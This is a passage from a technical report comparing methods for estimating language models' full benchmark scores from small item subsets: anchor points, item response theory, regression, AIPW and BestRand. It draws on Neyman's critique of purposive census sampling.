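| 3 | A program's loop counts from 0 up to and including 10. How many times does it run? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
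| 4 | A program adds 2 and 3 and prints the result. What does it print? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | What is the capital of Canada? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Questions 1 and 2 are worded similarly, but models X and Y solve only question 1. Questions 2 and 3 come from different subjects and share almost no words, yet the same models solve both. The answer to each is 11, and a model that forgets to count both ends of a range will answer 10. A text embedding would probably put the two fence questions in one group and the two programming questions in another, whereas the response matrix groups question 2 with question 3, and question 1 with questions 4 and 5.

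Something similar happens in real data. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) compared the results of 14 language models on six MMLU subjects and found each question's ten nearest neighbors, the questions on which the models' results were most alike. High-school physics and college physics questions were often not neighbors, although the two subjects share more vocabulary than any other pair of the six. A neighbor of a college chemistry question was as likely to be about clinical knowledge as about college chemistry. Topic still mattered, since about 60% of the neighbors of a high-school physics question came from the same subject. With only 14 models, the correlations are rough, so some of the odd pairings may be chance.

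### Anchor points

An *anchor point* is an item that stands for a group of items with similar results. Vivek and colleagues measure how similar two items are using the probability $p$ that each earlier model assigned to the correct answer. They convert $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and correlate the two items' values across the models. K-medoids clustering then picks $k$ items so that the other items correlate as strongly as possible with their closest picks. This is close to facility location, but it compares items by model results instead of text.

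To estimate a new model's score, they weight each anchor by the size of its group:

$$\hat{s}_m = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{|Q_i|}{N}\, y_{im},$$

where $Q_i$ is the group that anchor $i$ represents, $N$ is the number of items in the benchmark and $y_{im}$ is model $m$'s result on the anchor. In the invented table, two anchors could be question 1, which stands for three questions, and question 2, which stands for two. A new model that solves question 1 and fails question 2 gets an estimate of 3/5, or 60%. If it follows the old pattern, that is exactly its full score.

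But suppose the developers of the new model trained it heavily on code, so that it solves question 3 but still miscounts fence posts. Its full score is now 80%, but the estimate is still 60%. If the anchor were question 3 instead of question 2, the estimate would be 100%. The method relies on new models tending to miss the same questions together as old models did.

Vivek and colleagues tested anchor points on six language-classification tasks with 87 combinations of model and prompt. They drew 10 combinations at random to choose the anchors, ranked the other 77, and repeated this 100 times. The average rank correlation with the full benchmark (Kendall's tau), across subset sizes from 1 to 30 items, was 0.61 for weighted anchor points, 0.53 for random items, and 0.33 for items chosen by clustering general-purpose text embeddings.

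Anchors can also predict a model's answers to individual items. On a sentiment test with 872 sentences, 30 anchors chosen using the results of 60 other models were enough to predict Falcon-7B's answers to the remaining 842 with 92% agreement.

These tests drew old and new models from the same pool. When Vivek and colleagues used only BERT models, an older family of language models, the correlations between items did not carry over well to other families. They also found that anchor points stop improving as the subset approaches 100 items and can then do worse than a random subset.

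### The model behind tinyBenchmarks

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, had far more past results, from the public records of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They set a quarter of the models aside for testing, so clustering items directly by these records meant describing each item with almost 300 numbers, one for each remaining model. They expected many of the apparent similarities between items to be accidents of the particular models, so they also tried a shorter description from item response theory, which testing organizations use to analyze exams such as the SAT.

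In the two-parameter version, the probability that model $m$ solves item $i$ is

$$p_{im} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_i^\top \theta_m + \beta_i)}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is a short list of numbers for the model's abilities, $\alpha_i$ is how much the item depends on each ability, and a higher $\beta_i$ makes the item harder. With a single ability and $\alpha = 1$, a model with $\theta = 1$ has an 88% chance of answering an easy item with $\beta = -1$ correctly and a 27% chance on a hard one with $\beta = 2$. For a model with $\theta = 3$, the chances are 98% and 73%. A fitting procedure finds the abilities and item parameters that best explain the response matrix, which contains only zeros and ones. This gives each item at most 16 numbers. Maia Polo and colleagues cluster the items by these numbers and choose the item nearest the center of each cluster.

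The same formula helps with the estimate. A new model answers the chosen items, and the evaluator finds the abilities $\hat{\theta}$ that best fit its answers, keeping the item parameters fixed. The formula then gives a probability for every item that the model did not take. If $k$ of the $N$ items are in the subset, the estimate is

$$\hat{s}_{\text{p-IRT}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i \in S} y_{im} + \sum_{i \notin S} \hat{p}_{im}\right).$$

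Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 chosen items from a benchmark of 1,000, and its predicted probabilities on the other 900 average 62%. The estimate is (70 + 558)/1000, or 62.8%. This estimate barely depends on which items happen to be chosen, but it will be wrong if the formula describes the model badly. Because the cluster-weighted average is more sensitive to the choice of items, Maia Polo and colleagues combine the two in an estimator called gp-IRT, which balances bias against variance in the same way as Scales++. If the weighted average is 66% and gets 40% of the weight, the result is 0.4 × 66 + 0.6 × 62.8, or about 64.1%.

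They measure the bias of the formula's predictions on past models. They fit the formula to half of those models, give it each remaining model's results on half of the items, and check its predictions for the other half. The measured bias and the weighting based on it therefore reflect how well the formula fits models like the past ones.

In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues reported an average error of about 2 points on all four benchmarks they tried, using 100 items from each component test. That meant 600 items for the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 1,000 for the ten of HELM, and 100 each for MMLU and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares answers. For MMLU, 100 items replaced some 14,000, and in a random quarter of the models, only one had an error above 4 points. They also tested the newest quarter of the models separately and found that most methods still worked. But the recent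 models in their MMLU example all came out within three weeks, between December 30 and January 18, which is a short time in which to look for a change of generation. In a harder test with 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance, clustering by raw results became clearly less accurate, while clustering by item parameters lost only a little accuracy.

They expected larger errors for models that fail easy questions but solve hard ones, or that are much more capable than their predecessors, and recommended refreshing the items and parameters periodically. A few months later, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) confirmed that the full estimator was more accurate than simpler versions, but found that the small benchmarks gave larger errors on larger models. Better models also swapped ranks with each other more often, and comparisons between them usually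 matter most.

### Items on which models disagree

Representing every group of items is only one way to use past scores. An item that every model solves, such as item 1 in the response matrix at the start of this report, cannot help to tell models apart, so another approach is to look for items that split them. *DISCO* (2025) ranks the items by how much past models disagree on them and keeps the top $k$. One of its two measures of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

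$$\text{JSD}_i = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} q_{im}\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(q_{im}),$$

where $q_{im}$ is the set of probabilities that model $m$ gives to the possible answers and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If half of the models are certain of answer A and half are certain of answer B, the divergence is one bit. If every model is torn equally between A and B, it is zero, because the models all behave in the same way.

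The paper proves that the item with the highest divergence carries the most information about a model's full score. The proof concerns a past model picked at random, whose identity is hidden. If all the past models have different full scores, finding out the score is the same as finding out which model was picked, and an item's divergence equals the number of bits that the model's answer to it reveals about the model's identity.

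However, this applies to items one at a time, and the best single items do not always make the best subset. In the fence example, if we mark answers only as right or wrong, the models disagree most on questions 2 and 3, but once we include one of these questions, the other adds no information. A subset of these two would give X, Y and Z the same score of zero, although X and Y solve three of the five questions and Z solves none.

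Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, use a selection rule that corrects for this. Their paper, from May 2026, treats the whole problem as a familiar one in statistics. Each item is a possible input to a regression, the full score is the output, and the aim is to find a small group of inputs that predicts the output well. The rule is called *minimum redundancy maximum relevance*, or mRMR. It starts with the item that tells most about the full score and then keeps adding the item with the highest ratio

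$$g(i) = \frac{I(y_i, s)}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} I(y_i, y_j)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information (how many bits one quantity reveals about another), $s$ is the full score and $C$ is the set of items chosen so far. In the fence example, questions 2 and 3 each reveal 0.97 bits about the full score and question 1 reveals 0.72, so the rule begins with question 2. Question 3 then gets a ratio of only 1, because everything it reveals is already known. Question 1 shares just 0.17 bits with question 2 and gets 4.2. The rule adds question 1 (or 4 or 5, which tie with it), and the two chosen questions now separate all three levels of score.

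The plain average on such a subset would be a poor estimate because the rule favors items of medium difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues therefore fit a *ridge regression*, which gives each chosen item a weight and penalizes large weights. Their preferred version also includes products of pairs of items, so solving two particular items together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

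They tested this on the results of 448 models on seven benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and about 80 models on six benchmarks of HELM-Lite. They gave the method the full results of 15, 30 or 50 source models and kept 5%, 10% or 15% of the items. With 30 or 50 source models, their combination had smaller errors and better rank correlations than anchor points, gp-IRT and the plain average of a random draw. With 15, the combination had too little data to identify the informative items, and gp-IRT had lower errors.

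On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the typical error (the square root of the average squared gap) was 0.6 points for the new method, 2.0 for gp-IRT, 4.0 for a random draw and 8.1 for anchor points. These errors were measured on the source models, which makes every method that learned from those models look better than it should. Even with this advantage, anchor points did worse than the random draw. Adding a regression to the anchor points reduced their error considerably, which suggests that the weighted average caused much of it.

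mRMR's advantage was less clear on items with graded rather than right-or-wrong scores. On two document-summarization datasets, it did not consistently beat the best of 10,000 random subsets. On coding tests with several attempts per problem, anchor points plus regression did best with subsets of 10% or 15% of the benchmark.

### When new models are better than the old ones

Bowyer and colleagues chose their source models to cover the whole range of scores. A developer who has just trained the best model so far cannot do that. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this case in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. Each method could use a new model's results on only 50 items.

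In one experiment, they picked 75% of the models at random as source models and estimated the scores of the rest. In the other, they used the weaker half as source models and estimated the scores of the top 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Method | How it works | Similar models | Better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
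| Random draw + regression | Ridge regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Random search + regression | The same, with the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Double optimization | Optimizes the items and the regression together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Lasso | Regression that drops all but 50 items | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| PCA | Fills in the missing results from a few common patterns | 3.7 | 14.9 |
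| Anchor points, weighted | Average weighted by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points, predictor | Regression from each anchor to its group | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| p-IRT | Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| gp-IRT | p-IRT mixed with the weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | Random average, corrected with past scores | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Past scores clearly help on similar models. The simplest way to use them, a regression on randomly chosen items, cut the error of a random draw by 37% on average across the benchmarks. Anchor points and gp-IRT achieved smaller reductions, even with carefully chosen items. Picking the best of 10,000 random subsets for the regression increased the reduction only to 42%.

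Most of the benefit of past scores seems to come from using them to turn a model's results into an estimate, rather than to choose the items. An evaluator could therefore choose items by text or at random on the day a benchmark appears, then add a regression months later, when enough results exist, without changing the subset. Zhang and colleagues tested this only with random items, so we don't know how well it would work with items chosen by embeddings.

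On better models, the same regression was off by 13.6 points, about three times the error from simply averaging scores on the same kind of random sample. A likely reason is the penalty in ridge regression, which pulls every estimate towards the average score of the source models. If those models are all weak, it pulls a strong model's estimate too low. Bowyer and colleagues observed a mild form of this even within their range of scores, where their method overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest.

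Running more items does not solve the problem. With 200 items, the random draw's error on better models fell to 2.0 points, but the regression's was still 11.1. The item response methods were much more accurate on these models than the regressions, and gp-IRT with 50 items was almost as accurate as the random draw. But collecting the past results that gp-IRT needs would have given an evaluator no accuracy advantage over the random draw.

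Only AIPW beat the random draw on better models, on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The name stands for *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, a technique from the statistics of missing data. It starts with the plain average of $n$ random items and uses past scores only to correct for an unusually easy or hard draw. For each new model, it fits a regression on those $n$ items that predicts the model's result on an item from the source models' results on it. The estimate, with the constants simplified, is

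$$\hat{s} = \bar{y}_{\text{drawn}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{p}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{p}_{\text{drawn}}\right),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction over the drawn items or over the rest. Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the predictions average 64% on the drawn items and 60% on the rest. The draw was probably a little easy, so the estimate falls to 60 − 0.95 × 4, or 56.2%. If all the predictions were 20 points too low, the result would be the same, because only their difference enters. Bad predictions therefore make the correction less useful without shifting the estimate in one direction.

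The gains from AIPW are modest. On better models it reduced the random draw's error by about 13% with 50 items and by 2% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a random draw with twice as many items beats every other method, even on similar models. Their averages support this for better models, where the random draw had an error of 3.1 points with 100 items and AIPW had 4.0 with 50. On similar models, however, the random draw had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items, while the regression had 2.9 with 50.

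Being stronger is one way a model can differ from the source models. Zhang and colleagues measure overall similarity by the share of items that two models both get right or both get wrong, corrected for chance. Two models that each solve 70% of the items would agree on 58% of them by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree on 79%, their similarity is (79 − 58)/(100 − 58), or 0.5. Nearly every method that uses past scores had larger errors on models less similar to the source models, but the random draw showed no such pattern.

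The experiment with better models is a severe test because it leaves out the models between the weaker half and the top 30%. A team that adds each new model's full results to its records would face a smaller jump in ability. The jump would still usually be upward, since people mostly run benchmarks on models they hope are improvements. Bowyer and colleagues repeated this kind of test and also found that an AIPW-style correction is best for stronger models. They advise against using their own subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. When they held out whole model families, the differences between methods shrank, but their method generally remained the best. A new family seems less of a problem than a new level of ability, at least with 15 or more source models.

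### Building a subset from very few models

These methods do worse with fewer source models. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (November 2026), Ling, Zhong and colleagues used the results of just five models to build subsets containing 20% of the items, then tested them on models of other kinds. The methods included anchor points, tinyBenchmarks (with the gp-IRT estimator) and two newer ones, ZipBench and SparseEval. ZipBench adds artificial response records, created by majority vote among the real models, before it fits an item response model. SparseEval repeatedly swaps items in and out of the subset and trains a predictor, either linear or a small neural network. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

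| Method | Middle to extremes | Low to high scores | High to low scores | New families | Older to newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ZipBench | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| SparseEval, neural network | 16.1 | 16.4 | 21.6 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| SparseEval, linear | 18.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 22.5 | 24.3 |

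Every method in the table that learned from past scores did worse than the random draw in every column. ZipBench and tinyBenchmarks trailed it by half a point or less in all but one case, while the others were far behind. The exception in the paper is BestRand, the method it proposes, which uses a few models' scores only to choose among random draws.

The change of models does not explain all of this, because most of these methods had already done badly without one. In the main experiment of Ling and colleagues, on 44 text benchmarks with subsets of the same relative size, the error was 2.3 points for tinyBenchmarks, 6.4 for anchor points and 2.1 for the random draw. Only ZipBench, which its developers designed for small budgets, did slightly better than the random draw, with an error of 2.0.

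The small number of past models looks like the main cause. Five models can produce at most 32 different patterns of right and wrong answers on an item. A fifth of MMLU is about 2,800 items, so a method that tries to sort the benchmark into that many groups by model results can distinguish only 32 kinds of item, and most of its choices are arbitrary. Ling and colleagues also varied the number of models on 12 benchmarks, with records from up to 1,000 models. The methods that learn from scores improved as the number of models grew, and with hundreds of models the strongest were about as accurate as BestRand. The table is therefore good evidence against building a subset from five models' scores, but it doesn't show how well a subset built from 500 models' scores would perform under the same changes.

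Eighteen models may still be too few to establish which items are alike. Yao and colleagues divided their 18 models in three ways and, for each division, fitted item descriptions with a model in the style of item response theory. They then checked whether the three versions agreed about which items in a benchmark were similar. The rank correlation between versions ranged from 0.92 on Follow Bench, which tests instruction following, to 0.30 on Nexus Bench, which tests the use of software tools, and it was below 0.7 on many benchmarks. At 0.30, choosing different models would largely change which items appear similar.

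Simple statistics predict something like this. The correlation between two unrelated items across $M$ models has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, which is 0.5 for five models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.05 for 395. Thousands of items form millions of pairs, so with only 18 models, many unrelated items will look alike by chance.

The subsets that Yao and colleagues built from these scores were correspondingly weak. With 80 items, k-means clusters of the fitted descriptions had an overall error of 11.8%, compared with 8.4% for a random draw, though their capability error was slightly lower (19.9% against 21.3%). Two rules that score each item separately did far worse. Taking the 80 hardest items gave an error of 69%, and taking the 80 items whose results correlated best with models' overall scores gave 40%. In both cases they used plain averages within each benchmark, which cannot work for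 a deliberately hard subset. The rules also tended to pick items from a single benchmark.

In the same paper, Yao and colleagues used the records of 5,451 models on MMLU to choose among whole subjects rather than single questions. A model's scores on four of the 57 subjects explained about 92% of the variation in its scores on the others. One well-chosen subject explained 86%, so the records mostly show that some models are better than others at nearly everything. The test used a held-out 30% of these models, so it provides little evidence about a new generation of models.

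### One agent, measured 574 times

Companies that keep improving a single product have another kind of record, a response matrix whose rows are versions of one system rather than different models. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, September 2026) studies an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its benchmark has 519 questions, and one run takes about three hours. She and Lin collected 574 runs over 52 days, used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to build their subsets, and tested those subsets on the 287 later runs.

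Their simplest use of past scores was to sort the questions by difficulty, using an item response model with one number per question. They divided the sorted list into $k$ equal parts and took the middle question from each. They also tried clustering, as in tinyBenchmarks, and *adaptive testing*, which picks each question based on the answers so far. An adaptive test tends to pick questions that the agent has about an even chance of solving, because a nearly certain result reveals little. The table shows the average errors in percentage points. The three methods with fixed questions use the gp-IRT estimator, and the adaptive test uses a model with several abilities.

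| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Spread over difficulty | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Clusters of past results | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Clusters of item parameters | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive test, 200 questions | – | 1.0 | – |

The adaptive test was the most accurate, with an error of 1.03 points after 200 questions. Both clustering methods were less accurate than the random draw at 200 questions or more. She and Lin suggest that versions of one agent do not differ enough to show reliably which questions go together. They also point out that 200 of 519 questions is a large share of the benchmark, which makes a random draw hard to beat.

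Another idea was to skip questions with stable results and reuse their old answers. Skipping about 31% of the questions this way produced an error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 points for leaving out a similar share at random. Reusing old answers can hide part of an improvement, because an improved agent may start to solve questions that earlier versions always failed. The reused answers preserved the ranking of the runs much better than their scores.

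The company adopted the subset of questions spread across difficulty levels, even though the adaptive test had lower error. Its evaluation system runs many questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test needs each answer before it can select the next question. A fixed subset also lets developers compare two versions question by question.

This subset also worked well for other agents. She and Lin applied it without adjustment to 299 runs of five other agents, which used different tools, software and models. With 200 questions, the error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for a random draw, and the subset had the lower error at 11 of the 12 sizes. They also rebuilt the subset from progressively shorter histories. With 200 questions, a single day of 14 runs gave an error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 for the full four weeks.

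That seems to conflict with the failures of methods that had 5 or 18 models to learn from. The difference is probably due to how much each method has to learn. Ranking questions by difficulty takes one number per question, and a question that is hard for one agent is often hard for another. Measuring similarity between questions takes a number for every pair, and those numbers depend much more on which models supplied the results. The study covers one company's benchmark over less than two months, during which the agent changed little from day to day, so it doesn't show how long such a subset would stay accurate.

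### When a response matrix is worth using

Collecting past results just to shrink a benchmark is rarely worthwhile. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, regression reduced the error of a random draw by 37% on similar models. Since the error of a random draw falls with the square root of its size, 50 items with regression were about as good as 126 without it, or 76 fewer items per model. But the regression was trained on results from at least 63 models. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, 63 full runs produce 63,000 item results, and an evaluator would have to test about 830 more models to avoid running that many items. The calculation changes if the results already exist, as they do for some public leaderboards and for a team that has run the full benchmark on every version of its product.

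The number of models needed depends on the method. In the one case reported here, 14 runs were enough to order items by difficulty. Regression did well with 30 source models but struggled with 15 when it also had to identify the best items. Clustering items by their results seems to need hundreds of models, since it worked well with almost 300 and poorly with 5 and 18. Vivek and colleagues did get useful rankings from 10 models, but they used at most 30 items and had each model's confidence in every answer, which carries much more information than whether the answer was right or wrong.

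The age of the records matters less than whether they include models as good as the new one. Evaluators can check this easily by comparing the new model's score on the subset with the source models' scores on the same items. If the new model scores above all of them, a regression has to extrapolate, and there is little reason to trust its estimate. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any substantial change to an agent's model, prompts or tools, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period.

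It also helps to choose the items at random, because their plain average is then a sound estimate even for a model unlike any before it, and AIPW can improve on it slightly. The plain average means little if the items were chosen because old models disagreed on them most, so an evaluator without a trustworthy regression would have no estimate of the full score.

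## The case for a random draw

A random draw needs neither model scores nor the text of the items. Its supporters also claim that the average score on the drawn items is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors cancel out over all the subsets that could have been drawn, and that the results on those items can be used to estimate how large the error is likely to be.

We can check the first claim on the invented benchmark of six items, where model A solves everything except item 6. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six items. Ten of them include item 6, and model A scores 67% on those. It scores 100% on the other ten. The average over all 20 subsets is 83%, which is model A's full score. The same is true of any other model, including one that nobody has built yet, because each item appears in exactly half of the subsets. In general, each of $N$ items has a chance of $k/N$ of being in a draw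 of $k$. If $y_{im}$ is model $m$'s result on item $i$, its expected score on the draw is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k}{N}\,y_{im} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{im},$$

which is its full score. Ling and colleagues, in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, prove this without any assumption about the models. The proof does treat the model's results as independent of the draw. If a subset became public and developers tuned new models on it, those models would score too high on it.

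For the second claim, the evaluator can substitute the model's score on the draw for the unknown $p$ in the earlier standard-error formula. If a model solves 62 of 100 items drawn from 1,000, the standard error is 4.6 points, so its full score is probably between 53% and 71%.

By contrast, a rule such as facility location returns the same subset every time, so its errors can't cancel over repeated draws. The subset may well be more accurate than a random one, but we can't say anything about its error without an assumption about how text relates to results. For example, if the item nearest the center of a cluster tends to be the easiest of its kind, a subset of central items will give every model too high a score.

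One objection to a random draw is that an evaluator uses only one, and a small draw can give an estimate far from the model's score on the full pool, as the survey by Ling and colleagues notes. With 20 items from a pool of 1,000, the standard error for a model that solves 60% of the pool is nearly 11 points. A slightly biased method with a typical error of 3 points would be more useful if the evaluator could tell that its error was that small.

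### A census sample that matched on seven traits

Survey statisticians had a similar dispute about a century ago. In 1926, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which records of Italy's 1921 census to keep, because the original family sheets were due to be destroyed. They wanted a sample that could serve for research nobody had planned yet. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts, aiming to match the national averages of seven known traits, including the birth rate. This method is called *purposive selection*, and the traits are its *controls*.

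Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, reports that the sample matched the country's averages well on the seven controls but often poorly on other traits. The match was worse still for statistics other than averages, such as how widely a trait varied, even for the controls.

Neyman's explanation is that matching the birth rate gives the right average income only if income rises or falls in a straight line as the birth rate changes, which the method assumes without testing. When he plotted the two for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear.

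He also built an example with nine imaginary districts in three groups. One sample of four districts matched the control exactly, and when the relation was a straight line, Gini and Galvani's estimate from that sample was exactly right. Neyman then bent the relation step by step. In the last version, the true average was 3, but their estimate was 5.1. A second estimate, which scaled up each group's results to the size of the group, gave 2.9 from the same four districts. Neyman admits he could have built an example in which the second estimate did worse, but bending the relation had no effect on its error.

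When embeddings are used to choose a benchmark subset, they serve as the controls. They contain thousands of numbers rather than seven, so the subset can match the pool in much more detail. But a subset with the right mix of subjects could still contain too many one-step problems.

Gini and Galvani had rejected a random draw because 29 random districts had only about an 8% chance of coming close enough to the national average income. Neyman blamed the size of the districts, some of which had about a million inhabitants. He compared their method to staking £100 on a single bet instead of making a hundred small ones. This part of his criticism does not apply to an evaluator who picks individual benchmark items, but it does apply to one who picks a few whole subjects or whole benchmarks.

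Neyman called a sampling method "representative" only if we can estimate its accuracy "irrespectively of the unknown properties of the population studied". Random sampling within groups meets this standard, but purposive selection does not. He allowed an exception for studies of how one quantity changes with another, where deliberately choosing widely spread cases gives more precision. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how a model's accuracy falls as prompts get longer could reasonably choose prompts of very different lengths.

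*Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* (Kalton, 2023) says that Neyman's paper moved the field strongly towards random selection, and that most national statistical offices adopted it for their major surveys. Other kinds of sample have recently become more common again, partly because random sampling of people has become more expensive and less reliable. Benchmarks don't have this difficulty, since the evaluator has a complete list of the items and can use every item drawn.

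### When a draw is too easy for every model

The standard error describes one model at a time, but evaluators usually run many models on the same subset. If the draw contains too many easy items, nearly all the scores come out too high together. Ling and colleagues call the average of the models' signed errors the *common shift*. It has a standard deviation of

$$s = c(k)\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}, \qquad c(k) = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}.$$

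Here $M$ is the number of models and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one model's results over the items, which is 0.49 for a model that solves 60% of them. The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The formula assumes that all models have the same $\sigma$ and all pairs of models have the same $\rho$, which is only roughly true.

The table shows the standard deviation of the common shift, in percentage points, for a draw of 100 items from a pool of 1,000 and models that solve 60% of the pool. The value of 0.4 for $\rho$ is only an illustration.

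| Number of models | Unrelated models ($\rho = 0$) | Related models ($\rho = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.9 |

If the models were unrelated, their errors would cancel as we added more of them. With related models, only the term $(1-\rho)/M$ shrinks, and the common shift never falls below $c(k)\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. The remaining error comes from the items, so testing 20 more models on an easy draw produces 20 more scores that are too high. The same items tend to be hard for different language models, probably because the models have similar designs and overlapping training data. On 50 benchmarks that Ling and colleagues checked, an average of 99.4% of model pairs had positively related results.

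This explains why random draws usually work well but occasionally produce large errors. In this example, with many related models, a draw with no common shift still has an average error of about 2.9 points, because each model's score also varies by chance independently of the others. A draw that is 6 points too easy has an average error of about 6.1 points. Most draws are much closer to 2.9, but with 20 models, at least about 5% of draws will have an average error above 6 points.

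A common shift affects scores much more than rankings, since adding the same number of points to every model's score doesn't change their order. It also matters more when evaluators use the same subset for years, because the shift stays in their results. Subsets chosen by embeddings have a common shift too, but we can't use the formula to estimate its likely size.

### Choosing the best of many random draws

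Survey statisticians have since refined the balanced sampling of Gini and Galvani so that it also has the advantages of random selection, as *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review published by Statistics Canada, describes. Ling and colleagues do something similar for benchmarks with a method called BestRand. To choose $k$ items, it takes four steps:

1. Draw a pool of $4k$ items at random, or use the whole benchmark if it has fewer items than that, and run five *probe models* on the pool.
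2. Calculate each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 candidate subsets of $k$ items from the pool at random, and use the recorded results to calculate the five averages on each.
4. Keep the candidate whose averages are closest to those of the pool, and run all other models on that subset only.

The closest candidate is the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the probe models' scores on it and their scores on the pool. Suppose two probe models score 70% and 50% on the pool. A candidate on which they score 74% and 55% has a sum of 16 + 25 = 41 and is too easy for both. One on which they score 71% and 49% has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, so it is the better choice.

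BestRand therefore uses model scores, so it is not a content-only method. But it needs far fewer scores than most score-based methods, and a team could run five probe models on the day a benchmark appears. How well it works depends on how far items that are hard for the probe models are also hard for other models. If the probe models' results explained 75% of the variation in item difficulty, a perfect match would remove 75% of the variance of the common shift, halving its standard deviation. If they explained none of it, the chosen subset would be about as accurate as an ordinary random draw.

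Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks, using some models to build the subsets and others to measure the error. The table compares it with a random draw and the two strongest methods that learn from past scores, both of which had full results from the same five models. It shows average errors in percentage points for subsets of different relative sizes.

| Benchmarks | Method | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
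|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (44) | Random draw | 7.37 | 4.60 | 3.17 | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| | tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 4.94 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| | ZipBench | 6.48 | 4.35 | 3.03 | 2.02 | 1.10 |
| | BestRand | 6.27 | 3.92 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| Multimodal (16) | Random draw | 6.89 | 4.30 | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| | tinyBenchmarks | 7.58 | 4.21 | 2.88 | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| | ZipBench | 6.10 | 4.15 | 3.28 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
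| | BestRand | 6.16 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Agent (10) | Random draw | 13.32 | 8.22 | 5.48 | 3.65 | 1.82 |
| | tinyBenchmarks | 13.10 | 7.91 | 5.96 | 3.80 | 2.27 |
| | ZipBench | 12.17 | 8.07 | 5.53 | 3.90 | 2.08 |
| | BestRand | 11.94 | 7.30 | 4.82 | 3.14 | 1.56 |

BestRand had the lowest error in every column except one, where ZipBench was slightly better. Errors on the agent benchmarks are large partly because some of these benchmarks are small. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks in this test, so 2% of it is only two tasks.

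BestRand improves modestly on a random draw, on average. At 10% of a text benchmark, its error is 16% lower. By the sampling formula, a random draw from 1,000 items would need about 135 items to match BestRand's 100. But BestRand first needs 2,000 probe results (five models on 400 items), so it would save work only after the subset has been used to evaluate about 57 models. It would save work sooner if the probe models take little compute to run or the evaluator already has their results.

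The stronger argument for BestRand is that it avoids bad draws. On TruthfulQA, with 20% of the items, the average error fell from 2.35 to 1.64 points, and its standard deviation over repeated draws fell from 1.01 to 0.42. The gain was much smaller on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the error fell from 3.12 to 3.00 points. Perhaps more of the results on GPQA come from guessing, which the probe models cannot predict.

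BestRand barely changed the rankings. On text benchmarks, the average rank correlation with the full results was 0.921 for random draws and 0.922 for BestRand. This fits the theory, since BestRand mainly reduces an error that all the models share. Someone who only wants to rank models has little reason to run the probe models.

The random draw had beaten the methods that learn from past scores in the five tests on other kinds of models. BestRand did even better in those tests, with errors of 1.6 to 1.7 points. Like the random draw, it uses a plain average as its estimate, so it has no fitted formula that could fail on a new kind of model.

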